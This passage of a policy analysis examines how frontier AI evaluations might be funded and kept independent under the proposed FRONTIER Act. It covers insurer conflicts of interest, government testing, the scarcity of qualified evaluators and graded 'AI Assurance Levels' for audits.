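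Insurers also have conflicts of interest. They compete for premiums, and a handful of wealthy AI companies would be attractive clients. An insurer that asked for a less intrusive evaluation could win their business, and its managers might collect several years of bonuses before a claim showed that the premium had been too low. An insurer could also exclude a danger from the policy instead of testing for it. After an accident, the insurer would instead have reason to claim that the developer had concealed something.

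A well-drafted law could forbid such exclusions and make developers share losses above the limit of their private insurance. In the US system for nuclear operators, each reactor has private cover, and all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than that. AI developers under a similar scheme would have reason to object if a rival hired a weak evaluator, but they might also use complaints to slow each other down.

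The FRONTIER Act does not require insurance. Its immunity provision protects IVOs rather than developers, so a later law could require developers to carry insurance without changing that provision.

### Testing by the government

Government testers don't depend on anyone's fees and can keep the power to choose what they test. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Under that draft, CAISI, the US government's testing institute, would have licensed private independent verification organizations (IVOs). Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

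Governments find it hard to match the salaries that AI companies pay, and a shortage of reviewers would cause long waits, as in the CMVP. A two-year wait for a frontier model would amount to a ban, so officials would face great pressure to hurry. They might also face pressure from politicians who wanted a domestic company to win a race or had quarrelled with its chief executive. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that even the body that approves IVOs may need protection from political changes, budget restrictions and government salary limits.

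A government office could avoid much of the workload by repeating only parts of private evaluations. With about six very large developers reporting twice a year, it would have only around 12 reports to check. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that approves IVOs should not carry out evaluations itself, because that would create a conflict of interest. An office that found serious errors by an IVO it had approved would also be exposing its own mistake in approving it. Two separate offices could solve this, but each would need its own experts, who are scarce.

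### Too few evaluators

All these remedies need qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the AI companies. Many belong to the same social circles and hold similar views about which risks matter. These problems would remain even if someone else paid the evaluators.

Each of the twelve six-monthly reports must cover a company's safeguards, monitoring and internal use of its models. If each developer required ten specialists, six developers would require 60, well over METR's entire staff. The leading companies also release a new model about every two months, so a report could be out of date soon after publication. The FRONTIER Act would add to the work by requiring an IVO to issue a supplementary report within a week of deciding that an earlier finding no longer held.

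The bill makes some allowance for the shortage. IVOs may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, and the duty to retain an IVO begins only a year after the government first licenses one that has room for a client. But one IVO with room for one client would be enough to begin that year for every very large developer. If the government had licensed no others by the end of the year, some developers could not comply, and it would have to ignore the deadline or license firms it might otherwise have turned down.

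Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the common fund on training, new methods and proficiency tests. They suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without revealing which are tests. This improves on the usual proficiency test because it could catch evaluators who are skilled but careless with real clients. A simulated case would be hard to pass off as work for one of six well-known AI companies, so the method would probably suit evaluations of ordinary applications better.

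A government could also start with less demanding audits and require deeper ones as the profession grew. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

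Levels like these would let readers see how much an auditor had been able to check, and make it harder for a company to present a quick review as a thorough one. Readers still would not know whether a different auditor would have reached the same conclusion. For the deepest audits, a second auditor might not be available, because the work takes months inside the company and the few people with the necessary skills may already work for the evaluator the company chose.
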